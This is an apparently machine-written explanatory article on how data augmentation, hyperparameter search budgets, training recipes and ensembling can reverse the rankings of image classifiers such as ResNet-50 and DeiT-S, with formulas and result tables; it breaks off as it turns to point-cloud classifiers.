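# How data augmentation, hyperparameter search and ensembling change which classifier ranks first

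## What a ranking of classifiers measures

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "lorry", or a product review "positive" or "negative". A benchmark is a shared collection of examples with known answers and a rule for scoring. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of examples that the classifier labels correctly. Researchers rank classifiers by this score, and a new design usually has to beat the older ones to get much attention.

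Accuracy is measured on a trained model, so it depends on more than the classifier's design. Researchers also choose how to vary the training photographs, how fast and how long the model learns, how many attempts to make, and whether to report one model or several combined. Under some conditions, changing only these choices makes two classifiers swap places in the ranking, which is called a rank reversal.

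### Training, searching and scoring

Image classifiers are usually neural networks, which are functions with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps so that the network makes fewer mistakes on examples with known answers. The optimiser is the procedure that calculates each step. The architecture is the network's design, meaning how many layers it has and how they connect.

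A hyperparameter is a setting that people choose before training, rather than one the model learns from the data. The learning rate, which scales the size of each step, is the standard example. A configuration is the complete set of choices people make before training, and a training recipe is a named, fixed configuration for training one or more models. The original recipe for ResNet-50, a fifty-layer image network from 2015, used 90 passes through the training data. Its learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of 10 every 30 passes.

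Data augmentation means altering the training examples so that the model sees more variety. *HydraMix* (2025) explains that random crops and flips keep a model from relying on exactly where a feature appears in an image. Mixup blends two images and their labels, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label in the same proportions. CutMix pastes a rectangle of one image into another. These methods are now common, and *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports that the best image classifiers in the PyTorch software library use both Mixup and CutMix, along with two other kinds of augmentation.

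Researchers divide the labelled data into three sets. They train the model on the training set, choose a configuration by its score on the validation set and take the final score from the test set. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012), for example, uses a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 training, 2,000 validation and 50,000 test images. A separate test set is necessary because the choice of configuration has already adapted to the validation set. When data are scarce, researchers can make better use of them through cross-validation, in which they divide the data into, say, five parts, hold out each part in turn and average the five scores.

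A search for a good configuration runs a series of trials, each of which trains and scores one configuration. The search space is the set or distribution from which configurations are drawn. Grid search lists a few values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination, so three learning rates and three strengths of Mixup make nine trials. With the same number of trials, random search draws nine learning rates and nine strengths at random from the allowed ranges. The tuning budget is the number of trials, or the compute time, that a model's search may use. Equal numbers of trials can take different amounts of compute time, since some optimisers need more steps than others to finish a trial, but *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) reached the same conclusions with both units in its experiments.

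Ensembling combines several predictions into one. Suppose one configuration gives a photograph a 40% chance of showing a cat rather than a dog, and another gives it 80%. The plain average is 60%, so the pair answers "cat", while the first alone would have answered "dog". Post-hoc ensembling takes a weighted average of the predictions of configurations the researcher has already trained, with a weight chosen for each. Test-time voting averages one model's predictions over several altered copies of a test photograph, such as ten different crops. Averaging gains nothing when all the predictions agree, so it can help one kind of model much more than another.

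### When a better recipe changes the order

Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, put the matter in one line:

accuracy = f(A, T, N)

A is the architecture, T is the training setting, including all hyperparameters, and N is the noise in the measurement. Part of N is run-to-run variation, the spread in accuracy from repeating the same procedure with new data splits or new random seeds (the numbers that fix the random starting parameters and the order of the examples). Wightman and colleagues also include in N the upward bias from reporting the highest of many scores. A leaderboard shows measured accuracy, which depends on A, T and N, but readers tend to treat it as a measure of A.

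Leave noise aside for a moment. Suppose model 1 leads model 2 by a margin d under an old recipe, and a new recipe adds g1 points to the first and g2 to the second. Model 2 overtakes exactly when

g2 − g1 > d

If the recipe raises both classifiers' scores equally, their order stays the same, however large the gain. The order reverses only if the trailing classifier's gain exceeds the leader's by more than the original lead.

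In one set of experiments, a new training recipe reversed the order of two networks but preserved the order within a family. Wightman and colleagues developed the recipe, A2, for ResNet-50 and then applied it unchanged to other networks on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.1% under PyTorch's older recipe to 79.8%, while that of EfficientNet-B0, a smaller network, fell from 77.1% under its own published recipe to 76.8%. ResNet-50 therefore went from 1.0 point behind to 3.0 points ahead. Within the ResNet family, by contrast, the five sizes from 18 to 152 layers gained between 0.8 and 3.9 points and kept their order.

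The A2 recipe was tuned for ResNet-50, and nobody had adjusted it to suit EfficientNet-B0, so the first comparison doesn't show that ResNet-50 is the better architecture. An ideal comparison would train each architecture A with its own best setting, which Wightman and colleagues write as T*(A). They concede that nobody has the resources to find it. In practice, researchers search for a while and stop, so their results depend partly on how long they searched.

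### How the number of trials can change the leader

In a hypothetical example, configurations of model P score 90 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and configurations of model Q score 89 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. Q is therefore usually worse but more sensitive to its settings. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, and each trial is an independent random draw. Which model is better?

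The best of n scores lies below some value x only if all n of them do. If a single score lies below x with probability F(x), the best of n does so with probability F(x) multiplied by itself n times. The average of the best score follows from that distribution, and for normal scores it has a simple form, which Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, give as

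expected best of n = mean + standard deviation × c(n)

Here c(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It equals half the expected gap between the highest and lowest draws. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives a formula and a short program for computing that gap.

| Trials n | c(n) | Best of P | Best of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.00 | 89.00 |
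| 2 | 0.564 | 90.28 | 89.85 |
| 3 | 0.846 | 90.42 | 90.27 |
| 4 | 1.029 | 90.51 | 90.54 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 90.58 | 90.74 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 90.77 | 91.31 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 91.25 | 92.76 |

P leads by one point after one trial each. The two are level at about four trials, where c(n) equals 1, and at ten Q leads by 91.3 to 90.8. Only the number of trials changed, and it was always the same for both models. These scores are averages, and with one trial each Q would still come out ahead in roughly a quarter of comparisons.

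If only Q gets the extra trials and P keeps its single one, Q passes P's 90.00 at the third trial, when it would still be behind in an equal search. After ten trials Q leads by 1.3 points, compared with 0.5 when both models had ten. Unequal searching can even produce a difference between two copies of the same model. If P is entered twice under different names, once with one trial and once with ten, the second entry will beat the first by about 0.8 points on average.

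The formula is accurate for at least one real set of scores. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with recipe A2 under 100 different seeds and found a mean of 79.72% and a standard deviation of 0.10. From these values, the formula gives an expected best score of 79.97%, and the best they observed was 79.98%. When the settings vary as well as the seed, the normal approximation can be inaccurate. Bajgar and colleagues drew random hyperparameters for the AS Reader, a network that answers questions about short texts. The expected test score of the best model rose from 61.3% with one run to 63.3% with five, but only to 63.5% with twenty. If the scores had been normal, the last fifteen runs would have added about 1.2 points instead of 0.2. A model whose good scores bunch up just below a ceiling gains little from a long search, so an actual Q might need many more than four trials to catch P,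 or might never catch it. *Show Your Work* (2019) proposes a way to check this, which is to use real trials to estimate the tuning curve, the expected score of the best configuration at each tuning budget.

### Better configurations and lucky scores

The table uses the same score to choose the winner and to report its performance. A properly run search chooses the winner by its score on the validation set and then measures its performance on the test set. A configuration can rank first on the validation set because it is better, in which case it should also do well on new examples. It can also rank first because the examples it gets wrong happened not to be in the validation set, and that advantage disappears on other data.

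Bajgar and colleagues separate the two with one extra factor. If r is the correlation between validation and test scores across trials, then for normal scores

expected test score of the validation winner = mean + r × standard deviation × c(n)

with the mean and standard deviation taken from the test scores. When r is 1, everything that the search gains is real. When r is 0 it gains nothing, however long it runs.

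They also measured the correlation. With all settings fixed, so that only the seed varied, it was 0.10 and 0.18 for two networks, one of them a ResNet and the other the AS Reader. With random hyperparameters the AS Reader's correlation rose to 0.83. This makes sense. Seeds change little about how good a network is, so the best seed on the validation set is mostly a lucky one, whereas a bad learning rate hurts on any data. (Theirs are rank correlations, which only approximate the r of the formula.)

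If both models in the example have the same r, and their test scores have the same spread as their validation scores, Q overtakes P on the test set when r × c(n) exceeds 1. With r = 0.83, this happens at the sixth trial rather than the fourth, and Q leads by 0.3 instead of 0.5 after ten trials. With r = 0.10, it doesn't happen for any number of trials that anyone could run. After ten trials, P leads 90.1 to 89.2 on the test set, although Q has the higher validation score. So a reversal in validation scores may not appear on the test set, and the budget alone doesn't determine whether it does.

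*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) examines how often luck misleads real searches, using the published records of seven large tuning studies. It looks for runs in which the search dropped a configuration for one that scored better on validation data but worse on test data. Excluding runs in which tuning barely helped, about 60% showed no such loss. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the default or the first configuration tried.

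More data and repeated cross-validation made the problem rarer. It also varied with the kind of model, which matters more for a ranking. On small data sets, CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, lost far more in this way than a plain linear model did. If luck in the search hurt every model equally, the ranking would stay the same, as it does when every model improves equally.

### How fast the search space grows

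A researcher might hope to avoid all this by trying everything. A count shows why that fails. Take a modest list of augmentation choices, mostly with values that appear in published ResNet-50 recipes:

- random distortions: off, or one of three strengths (4 options)
- Mixup: off, or one of three strengths (4)
- CutMix: on or off (2)
- erasing a random patch of the image: on or off (2)
- several altered copies of one image in the same training step: on or off (2)

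That makes 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 128 combinations. Three optimisers, four learning rates for each, three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and two schedules for lowering the learning rate multiply this by 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72, giving 9,216 configurations. Another on-or-off choice would double that number. One run of A2 took Wightman and colleagues 55 hours on a machine with four graphics processors, so running all 9,216 configurations on that machine would take about 58 years.

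Grid search tries every combination of the listed values, so its number of trials is the product of the lengths of all the lists. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) shows that with 60 trials and six hyperparameters, a grid can test only about two values of each. Random search tests 60 different values of each in the same number of trials. This matters because, as Bergstra and Bengio found, only a few hyperparameters have much effect on most data sets, though which ones varies, and a grid spends most of its trials changing those that have little effect.

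If good configurations fill a share p of the search space, n trials of random search find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, calculate that 23 trials give a 95% chance when p is one eighth. When p is one sixty-fourth, the same chance requires 191 trials. Two models whose best configurations are equally good can therefore perform very differently after 23 trials, simply because one is harder to tune.

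The share p depends on how the search space is defined, and a search can't find a good configuration outside that space at any budget. Franceschi and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment on product reviews that tuned a logistic regression (a linear classifier) along with the method for turning text into numbers, which other researchers had fixed in advance. The tuned linear model reached 91.56%, compared with 91.58% for one convolutional neural network and 92.22% for a more elaborate one on the same reviews.

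### Four questions behind a comparison

"Which classifier is better?" can stand for at least four different questions, and P and Q show that the answers need not agree.

One question is how accurate each architecture A can be at best, under T*(A). Most readers probably think a leaderboard shows this. No finite search can determine it, and for P and Q there is no best accuracy, since a normal distribution has no highest value. Long searches give lower bounds, and comparing these is fair only if the searches were about equally thorough for every model.

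Somebody with a fixed amount of computing time will care more about the accuracy a classifier can reach in that time. There is a definite winner for each computing budget, but P wins with one trial and Q with ten. The published winner may have been tuned with a larger budget than the reader has. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) gives the example of RoBERTa, a language model that did better than its predecessor BERT partly because its makers tuned it more.

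Many users never tune anything, so the relevant figure for them is accuracy with default settings. A model's average over random configurations is a poor guide to this figure, because the default is one configuration that somebody chose, often with care. Bagnall and Cawley (2017), in *On the Use of Default Parameter Settings in the Empirical Evaluation of Classification Algorithms*, found that the difference between default and tuned settings of one method can be as large as the difference between a leading method and an uncompetitive one. They conclude that a new method should be compared with tuned rivals. That is right for a claim about what a method can do, but the default score is the correct one to report when the claim is about performance without tuning.

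The last question, and the main one for papers on new architectures, is what the architecture contributes by itself. The natural way to measure this is to hold the recipe T fixed and swap the architecture, but the resulting difference, f(A1, T) − f(A2, T), holds only for that T. Wightman and colleagues found that ResNet-50 beat DeiT-S, a network of similar size but a different type, under the recipe they had tuned for ResNet-50, and lost to it under the one they had tuned for DeiT-S. The difference would be a single number attributable to the architecture alone only if every recipe improved both architectures equally.

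## ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on ImageNet under two training recipes

The reversal between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S is based on four training runs, one for each network under each recipe. The lead under one recipe is too small to trust, but the runs still clearly show that a recipe can favour one architecture over another.

### Two ways of processing an image

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. Its layers slide small filters (grids of learned numbers) across the image and record how well each spot matches. The same filter runs over every position, so a network that has learned to detect an ear in one corner can detect it in the others. This property is called translation equivariance. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) calls it the most important of the assumptions about images built into convolutional networks. ResNets also have skip connections, which carry earlier results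 forward and add them to the output of a later block (*Transformation Behavior of Images in Latent Space*, 2026).

DeiT-S is a vision transformer, or ViT. It cuts a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for its position. Each layer then uses self-attention, which updates every patch with a weighted average of information from all the patches, with weights that depend on their content. Apart from the division into patches, little in the design is specific to images, so the network has to learn from examples that a cat on the left of a photograph belongs to the same class as a cat on the right.

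The two networks are similar in size. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters and needs 4.1 billion arithmetic operations per image, while DeiT-S has 22.0 million and needs 4.6 billion.

### What a modern recipe contains

Wightman and colleagues designed three recipes for ResNet-50, called A1, A2 and A3, which differ mainly in training length. The table compares them with the older PyTorch recipe and the one published with DeiT. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

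| | PyTorch | DeiT | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 90 | 300 | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Training image width (pixels) | 224 | 224 | 224 | 224 | 160 |
| Optimiser | SGD | AdamW | LAMB | LAMB | LAMB |
| RandAugment strength | none | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Mixup | none | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CutMix | none | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Repeated augmentation | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
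| Label smoothing | none | 0.1 | 0.1 | none | none |
| Stochastic depth | none | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | none |
| ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | 76.1 | 78.4 | 80.4 | 79.8 | 78.1 |

RandAugment applies a few randomly chosen distortions, such as a shift, a shear or a change of colour, to each image at a set strength. The Mixup number controls how evenly two images are blended. At 0.1 one image nearly always dominates, and at 0.8 even blends are much more common. Repeated augmentation puts several differently altered copies of an image into the same training step. Label smoothing moves a little weight from the correct category to the others, which discourages overconfident predictions. Stochastic depth skips randomly chosen layers during training. All of these make the training set harder to memorise.

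LAMB gave Wightman and colleagues the most consistent results of the three optimisers in the table with their large batches of 2,048 images per step. Their recipes also lower the learning rate along a smooth curve instead of in sudden drops, and change how the network is scored on blended images. A2 treats both categories in a blend as fully present, instead of giving them shares that add up to one. Switching back to shares lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 0.3 points.

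An ingredient's effect depends on the rest of the recipe. Stochastic depth raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.4 points in the 600-epoch recipe and lowered it by 0.5 in the 100-epoch one. Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, found the same kind of dependence when they added ingredients one at a time to ResNet-200, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. Lengthening the training from 90 to 350 epochs lowered accuracy by 0.5 points because the network overfitted, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training images. The extra epochs helped only after they had added label smoothing and other protections against overfitting. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network, also lowered accuracy by 0.3 points at first, but when they reduced weight decay to compensate, accuracy rose by 1.5 points. Testing dropout alone would therefore have made a useful ingredient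 look harmful. In total, training changes raised ResNet-200's accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2% with no change to its architecture.

### The four runs

Wightman and colleagues tuned A2 for ResNet-50 and a recipe called T2 for DeiT-S, using 300 epochs and the same batch size for both. They report putting significant effort into each but don't give the number of trials. T2 raised DeiT-S's accuracy from the originally published 79.8% to 80.4%. They don't list T2's settings, so readers can't tell which ones produced the gain.

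They tested all four trained networks on the standard ImageNet validation images and on ImageNet-V2, a separate set of 10,000 photographs. The figures are percentages.

| Network | ImageNet, A2 | ImageNet, T2 | V2, A2 | V2, T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 80.4 | 68.1 | 69.2 |

On ImageNet, ResNet-50 leads DeiT-S by 0.3 points under A2, and DeiT-S leads by 1.2 under T2. ResNet-50's accuracy under A2 has a standard deviation of 0.10 across seeds. DeiT-S's variation was not measured here, but if it is about the same, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The 1.2-point lead is more than eight times that, which is too large to be luck. The 0.3-point lead is only about twice that, and ResNet-50's 79.9% came from a seed that scored 0.13 points above the average over 100 seeds. Measured from that average,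 ResNet-50 leads by about 0.1, which is effectively a tie.

The evidence that the recipes favour different networks is much stronger. Switching from A2 to T2 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.7 points and raised DeiT-S's by 0.8, so the gap between them changed by 1.5 points. The combined noise of the four runs gives that change a standard deviation of about 0.2, so it is far too large to be chance. The choice of recipe therefore decides whether DeiT-S has a clear lead, but it is less certain that ResNet-50 ever has one.

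On ImageNet-V2, DeiT-S leads under both recipes. Its lead is 1.3 points under T2 but only 0.2 under A2, which is 20 photographs out of 10,000 and less than the seed-to-seed deviation of 0.23. ResNet-50 scored no lower under T2 than under A2 on these images. Wightman and colleagues tuned both recipes on the ordinary ImageNet validation images, so A2's advantage for ResNet-50 there may come partly from adaptation to those particular photographs. But seed noise on the smaller ImageNet-V2 set could also hide a loss of half a point, and these data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

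When each network is trained with the recipe tuned for it, DeiT-S beats ResNet-50 by 0.5 points on ImageNet and by 1.3 on ImageNet-V2. Of the results in the table, these come closest to comparing each architecture at its best, provided the two searches were about equally thorough.

### A short recipe and a long one

Wightman and colleagues also trained many other networks with all three of their recipes, unchanged. These include two smaller networks, ResNet-18 and ViT-Ti, and DeiT-S, which is listed as ViT-S. The last row shows each network's accuracy under an earlier published recipe.

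| Recipe | ResNet-18 | ViT-Ti | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 (100 epochs) | 68.2 | 66.7 | 78.1 | 73.8 |
| A2 (300 epochs) | 70.6 | 74.1 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
| A1 (600 epochs) | 71.5 | 74.7 | 80.4 | 80.6 |
| Earlier recipe | 69.8 | 72.2 | 76.1 | 79.8 |

ResNet-18 leads ViT-Ti by 1.5 points under A3 and trails it by 3.2 under A1. Each figure comes from one run, but typical seed noise is too small to explain either gap. This makes the rank reversal more convincing than the one between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, where ResNet-50 leads by 4.3 points under A3 but the two are within 0.2 points of each other under A2 and A1.

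A3 and A1 differ in more than training length. A3 trains on images 160 pixels wide and tests on images 224 pixels wide, so a vision transformer trains on 100 patches per image and is tested on 196. A3 also drops repeated augmentation and stochastic depth. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training length.

Chou (2026), in *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, trained 522 networks of a ViT-S variant at full resolution for between 30 and 300 epochs. Going from 90 to 300 epochs raised the best accuracy from 77.4% to 79.8%, a gain of 2.4 points. Wightman and colleagues saw ViT-S gain 5.8 points between A3 and A2. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ in other ways, but it suggests that training length explains less than half of the drop under A3, and that the small images, or settings that didn't suit a short run, explain the rest.

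Chou's main finding is that the right amount of augmentation depends on training length. With random crops, a lower minimum size means stronger augmentation. After 30 epochs, networks whose crops covered at least 25% of the photograph reached 69.7% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for those whose crops could be as small as 2.5%. After 300 epochs, the networks with the 2.5% minimum did better, at 79.8% compared with 78.9%. Chou suggests that strong augmentation delays memorisation, which only matters if training lasts long enough for memorisation to begin. If so, using the same augmentation for both training lengths puts at least one of them at a disadvantage.

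### Why augmentation helps some networks more than others

Convolutional networks have some of what augmentation teaches built in, so training on shifted images teaches a ResNet much less than it teaches a vision transformer. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) starts from this idea. Its method cuts the main object out of a photograph, fills the hole, and pastes the object onto another background at a random position and a varied size. The researchers added this to a moderately strong set of augmentations and trained each network three times. ViT-S rose from 79.1% to 81.4%, and ResNet-101 from 79.4% to 80.4%. The change in augmentation alone reversed their ranking, and the standard deviations, all 0.1, were smaller than the gap between the networks both before and after.

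Size matters as well as type. A larger network can memorise more, so it has more to gain from anything that makes memorising harder. Nauen and colleagues also trained one vision transformer design in three sizes, from small (S) to large (L), with increasing augmentation:

| Augmentation | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, flip and colour changes | 71.9 | 69.5 | 68.3 |
| RandAugment | 76.3 | 75.5 | 74.7 |
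| RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix | 80.1 | 81.9 | 79.3 |
| The same with ForAug | 80.0 | 81.9 | 82.4 |

With the weakest augmentation the smallest network is best and the largest is worst, and with the strongest the order reverses. (The 79.3% for ViT-L is unreliable, because its three runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points.) A researcher who had used only the first row would have concluded that making vision transformers larger wastes computing time. The gain from an augmentation also depends on what the recipe already contains, since in the last row ForAug adds nothing to ViT-S once RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix are in place.

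It is only partly true that transformers need augmentation more than convolutional networks do. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) measured the benefit of augmentation in extra training images. They trained networks on different amounts of data, with and without augmentation, and fitted a curve to each set of results. If a network needs x images with augmentation and y images without it to reach the same accuracy, the augmentation is worth y − x images. For a ResNet-18 trained on 50,000 small images in ten categories, one strong augmentation method was worth about 100,000 extra images.

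The value was similar for three convolutional designs, and it rose with the width of ResNet-18. It was notably small for Swin, a transformer that works in stages and mostly compares patches with their neighbours, and large for ConvMixer, a simpler network that also cuts images into patches. Geiping and colleagues point out that Swin has many features designed for vision, whereas ConvMixer is much more general. On this account, the value depends on how much knowledge about images the designers built into the network, which the label "transformer" does not reliably indicate.

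Swin's results on sonar images are the opposite. *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (2026) describes separate searches for good augmentations for Swin and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Swin benefited from almost every augmentation and gained nearly 10 points of average precision, a measure of how well a detector ranks true targets above false ones. *A Comparison of Data Augmentation Methods for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2026), also on sonar, reports that nearly every augmentation helped both Swin and ResNet-152, but Mixup and added speckle noise didn't help ResNet-152. Whether an augmentation helps a given network seems to depend on the data too, and no published rule predicts it reliably.

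### How much of a new design's lead belongs to the recipe

Vision transformers came with new training methods, and early comparisons often used ResNets trained with older ones. To measure how much this mattered, Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 under a recipe close to those of DeiT and Swin, with 300 epochs, AdamW, Mixup, CutMix, RandAugment, label smoothing and stochastic depth. Averaged over three seeds, accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8%. The smallest Swin scores about 81.3%, so the recipe accounted for roughly half of its apparent 5.2-point lead.

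"A ConvNet for the 2020s" then kept the recipe fixed and changed ResNet-50 step by step to resemble Swin, without adding attention. Moving layers between the network's stages gave 79.4% accuracy. A different type of convolution in wider layers helped bring it to 80.5%, and removing most of the activation functions (the simple non-linear steps between layers) brought it to 81.3%. Removing some normalisation layers as well brought it to 81.4%, which passed Swin. The finished design is called ConvNeXt.

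Because the recipe stayed the same, these later gains come from the architecture, at least under that recipe, which was taken from transformer training. A2, which also runs for 300 epochs, gives an unmodified ResNet-50 an average of 79.7%, almost a percentage point more than Liu and colleagues' starting value. This reduces Swin's lead from 2.5 points to about 1.6. Liu and colleagues also chose each change by how well it worked under their recipe, so ConvNeXt's design may be partly specific to that recipe.

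Better training does not always shrink a new architecture's lead. In *Visual Transformers*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2020) replaced the last stage of a ResNet with transformer layers and called the result a VT-ResNet. They compared it with the plain ResNet under the old 90-epoch recipe and under a stronger recipe with 400 epochs, more augmentation, and distillation, in which the network also learns from the outputs of a better network.

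| Network | Old recipe | Stronger recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.9 | 73.8 |
| VT-ResNet-18 | 72.1 | 76.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 77.7 |
| VT-ResNet-34 | 75.0 | 79.9 |

The lead grew from 2.2 to 3.0 points in the first pair and from 1.7 to 2.2 in the second. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting under the old recipe, where VT-ResNet-18 was 7.9 points better than ResNet-18 on the training images but only 2.2 better on new ones. It was therefore using some of its capacity to memorise training images, and the stronger recipe redirected more of that capacity to classifying new ones. The increases are small and Wu and colleagues don't report the spread over seeds, but the ranking clearly held.

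The paper's headline gains of 4.6 to 7 points over ResNets come from a less careful comparison, between new networks trained with the stronger recipe and plain ResNets trained with the old one. For the 18-layer pair, the gain falls from 7 points to 3.0 when both networks use the same recipe. The new 50-layer network scored 80.6%, compared with 76.0% for a ResNet-50 trained with the old recipe. A year later, the A1 recipe raised the plain ResNet-50 to 80.4% without distillation.

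### One recipe for all, or one for each

These cases support different ways of comparing architectures fairly. One is to train every network with the same recipe, so that only the architecture differs. *Do We Need Reformer for Vision?* (2025) takes this approach to compare two kinds of attention. It uses the same number of layers, patch size, batch size, optimiser settings and learning-rate schedule for both networks, and gives both the same convolutional first stage, so that any remaining difference should come from the attention.

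Earlier studies had found transformers more robust than convolutional networks to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that this difference disappeared in 2021, when Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the same recipe as DeiT-S. The transformer kept its advantage on unusual images, such as corrupted or stylised photographs.

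The objection to a common recipe is that it usually comes from one of the competitors. *Unifying Convolution and Attention via Convolutional Nearest Neighbors* (2025), for example, trains a range of networks on ImageNet under Swin's published protocol. If Wightman and colleagues had used only A2 or only T2, their comparison would have been controlled by the usual standard, but the winner would have depended on which recipe they picked.

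A mismatch between a model and its training recipe is sometimes visible during training. *Neural Networks for Predicting Permeability Tensors of 2D Porous Media* (2025) compares ResNets, ConvNeXts and vision transformers, all trained with the same technique, at predicting how fluid flows through rock. The ResNets' validation scores fluctuated much more than the ConvNeXts'. The researchers suspect the learning-rate schedule, which isn't the usual one for ResNets, but they didn't tune it further because they found the final results satisfactory.

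A plain, neutral recipe doesn't solve the problem either. Bello and colleagues accept that short training with little augmentation makes comparison with earlier work easier, but they doubt that the resulting ranking would hold under better training. The results for the three sizes of vision transformer support their doubt.

Supporters of the common recipe can reasonably reply that tuning every network separately takes a lot of computing time and is very hard to do equally. One run of A2 takes 220 processor-hours for ResNet-50 and 272 for ViT-S. A modest search of 23 trials would therefore take about 5,100 hours for one and 6,300 for the other, so an equal number of trials means unequal computing time. The search spaces can't be identical, because a learning rate that suits one optimiser can be useless for another. Effort and experience differ too. A laboratory that has spent years on transformers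 will probably find a good transformer recipe sooner, and readers can't check a claim of "significant effort".

Separate recipes can also introduce new differences. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt each follow a 20-epoch schedule and ViT-B/16 follows a 90-epoch one, but the researchers evaluate all three at epoch 20. At that point, ViT-B/16 is less than a quarter of the way through its schedule and its learning rate is still high. This is not a problem for the researchers, who are studying how the number of categories affects each network separately, but using these networks to rank architectures would mean comparing two finished models with an unfinished one.

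Both sides have a point, but they are mostly answering different questions. One asks what the architecture contributes under a given recipe, and the other asks how accurate it can be at best. When comparing only two or three networks, it makes sense to train every network under every recipe, as Wightman and colleagues did. This took only two additional runs after the tuning, and without them nobody would have seen that the size of the lead depended on the recipe.

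Even an agreed recipe may differ in practice between software libraries. Chou found that PyTorch's standard random crop draws the crop's area uniformly, while TensorFlow's draws its height uniformly and so produces more small crops. With identical settings, this lowered the vision transformer's accuracy by up to 2.5 points after 30 epochs. After 300 epochs the difference was at most 0.4 points, which is still larger than ResNet-50's lead over DeiT-S under A2.

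Many comparisons download trained networks instead of training them with a common recipe or tuning each one separately. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) lists the settings behind a typical selection. The networks had trained for 300 to 600 epochs, with three different optimisers among them, and one network had used a far larger collection of photographs. Copying old accuracy figures is risky for the same reason. In an example from *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026), a new method seemed to gain 9.0 points over stored baseline accuracies, but retraining the baselines turned the gain into a loss of 3.9 points.

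### Convolutional networks and transformers in 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons disagree on which model ranks first. Nauen and colleagues trained several model families on ImageNet with the same set of augmentations. Before they added ForAug, ResNet-101 and the transformer Swin-S tied at 79.4% accuracy. With ForAug, Swin-S scored 0.2 points higher than ResNet-101, and ViT-S, a plain vision transformer, scored higher than both.

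Studies in specialised fields mostly start from networks pretrained on a large general collection of images. In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026), the strongest convolutional network scored close to two leading transformers on microscope images, with no significant difference from either. Among the transformers, cutting images into smaller patches raised the score by 0.9 points.

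In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B beat the transformer ViT-B/16 on chest X-rays in five of six comparisons when the researchers adapted only a small number of parameters. It also did better when they retrained all of the parameters. In the sonar studies, the transformer Swin did much better than the convolutional ResNet-152 in every experiment. However, Swin dates from 2021 and ResNet-152 from 2015, so ConvNeXt would have been a fairer comparison.

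*Vision Transformers for Cosmological Fields* (2025) reports that Swin seemed better than convolutional networks on clean simulated maps of matter in the universe, but that this lead vanished when the researchers added realistic noise. Plain vision transformers did worse than both. Pretraining improved Swin a great deal, especially with little data, but hardly changed the convolutional networks' performance. So pretraining, like augmentation, can affect this ranking.

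None of these studies tunes both convolutional networks and transformers from scratch on ImageNet with an equal, recorded number of trials. The sonar study comes closest to giving each network its own recipe because it searches for augmentations separately, but it covers one specialised task and leaves most other settings untuned. On the present evidence, good modern networks from the two families perform so similarly that the recipe, the pretraining or the data can each change which ranks first. Plain vision transformers, however, fall clearly behind when training is short or data are scarce and nothing compensates.

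## Point-cloud classifiers under different augmentation, checkpoint and voting rules

Whether DeiT-S clearly beat ResNet-50 depended on the training recipe, but the researchers scored both networks the same way. For classifiers of three-dimensional shapes, the scoring rules differed as well as the recipes, and some rules raised the result by using the test set.

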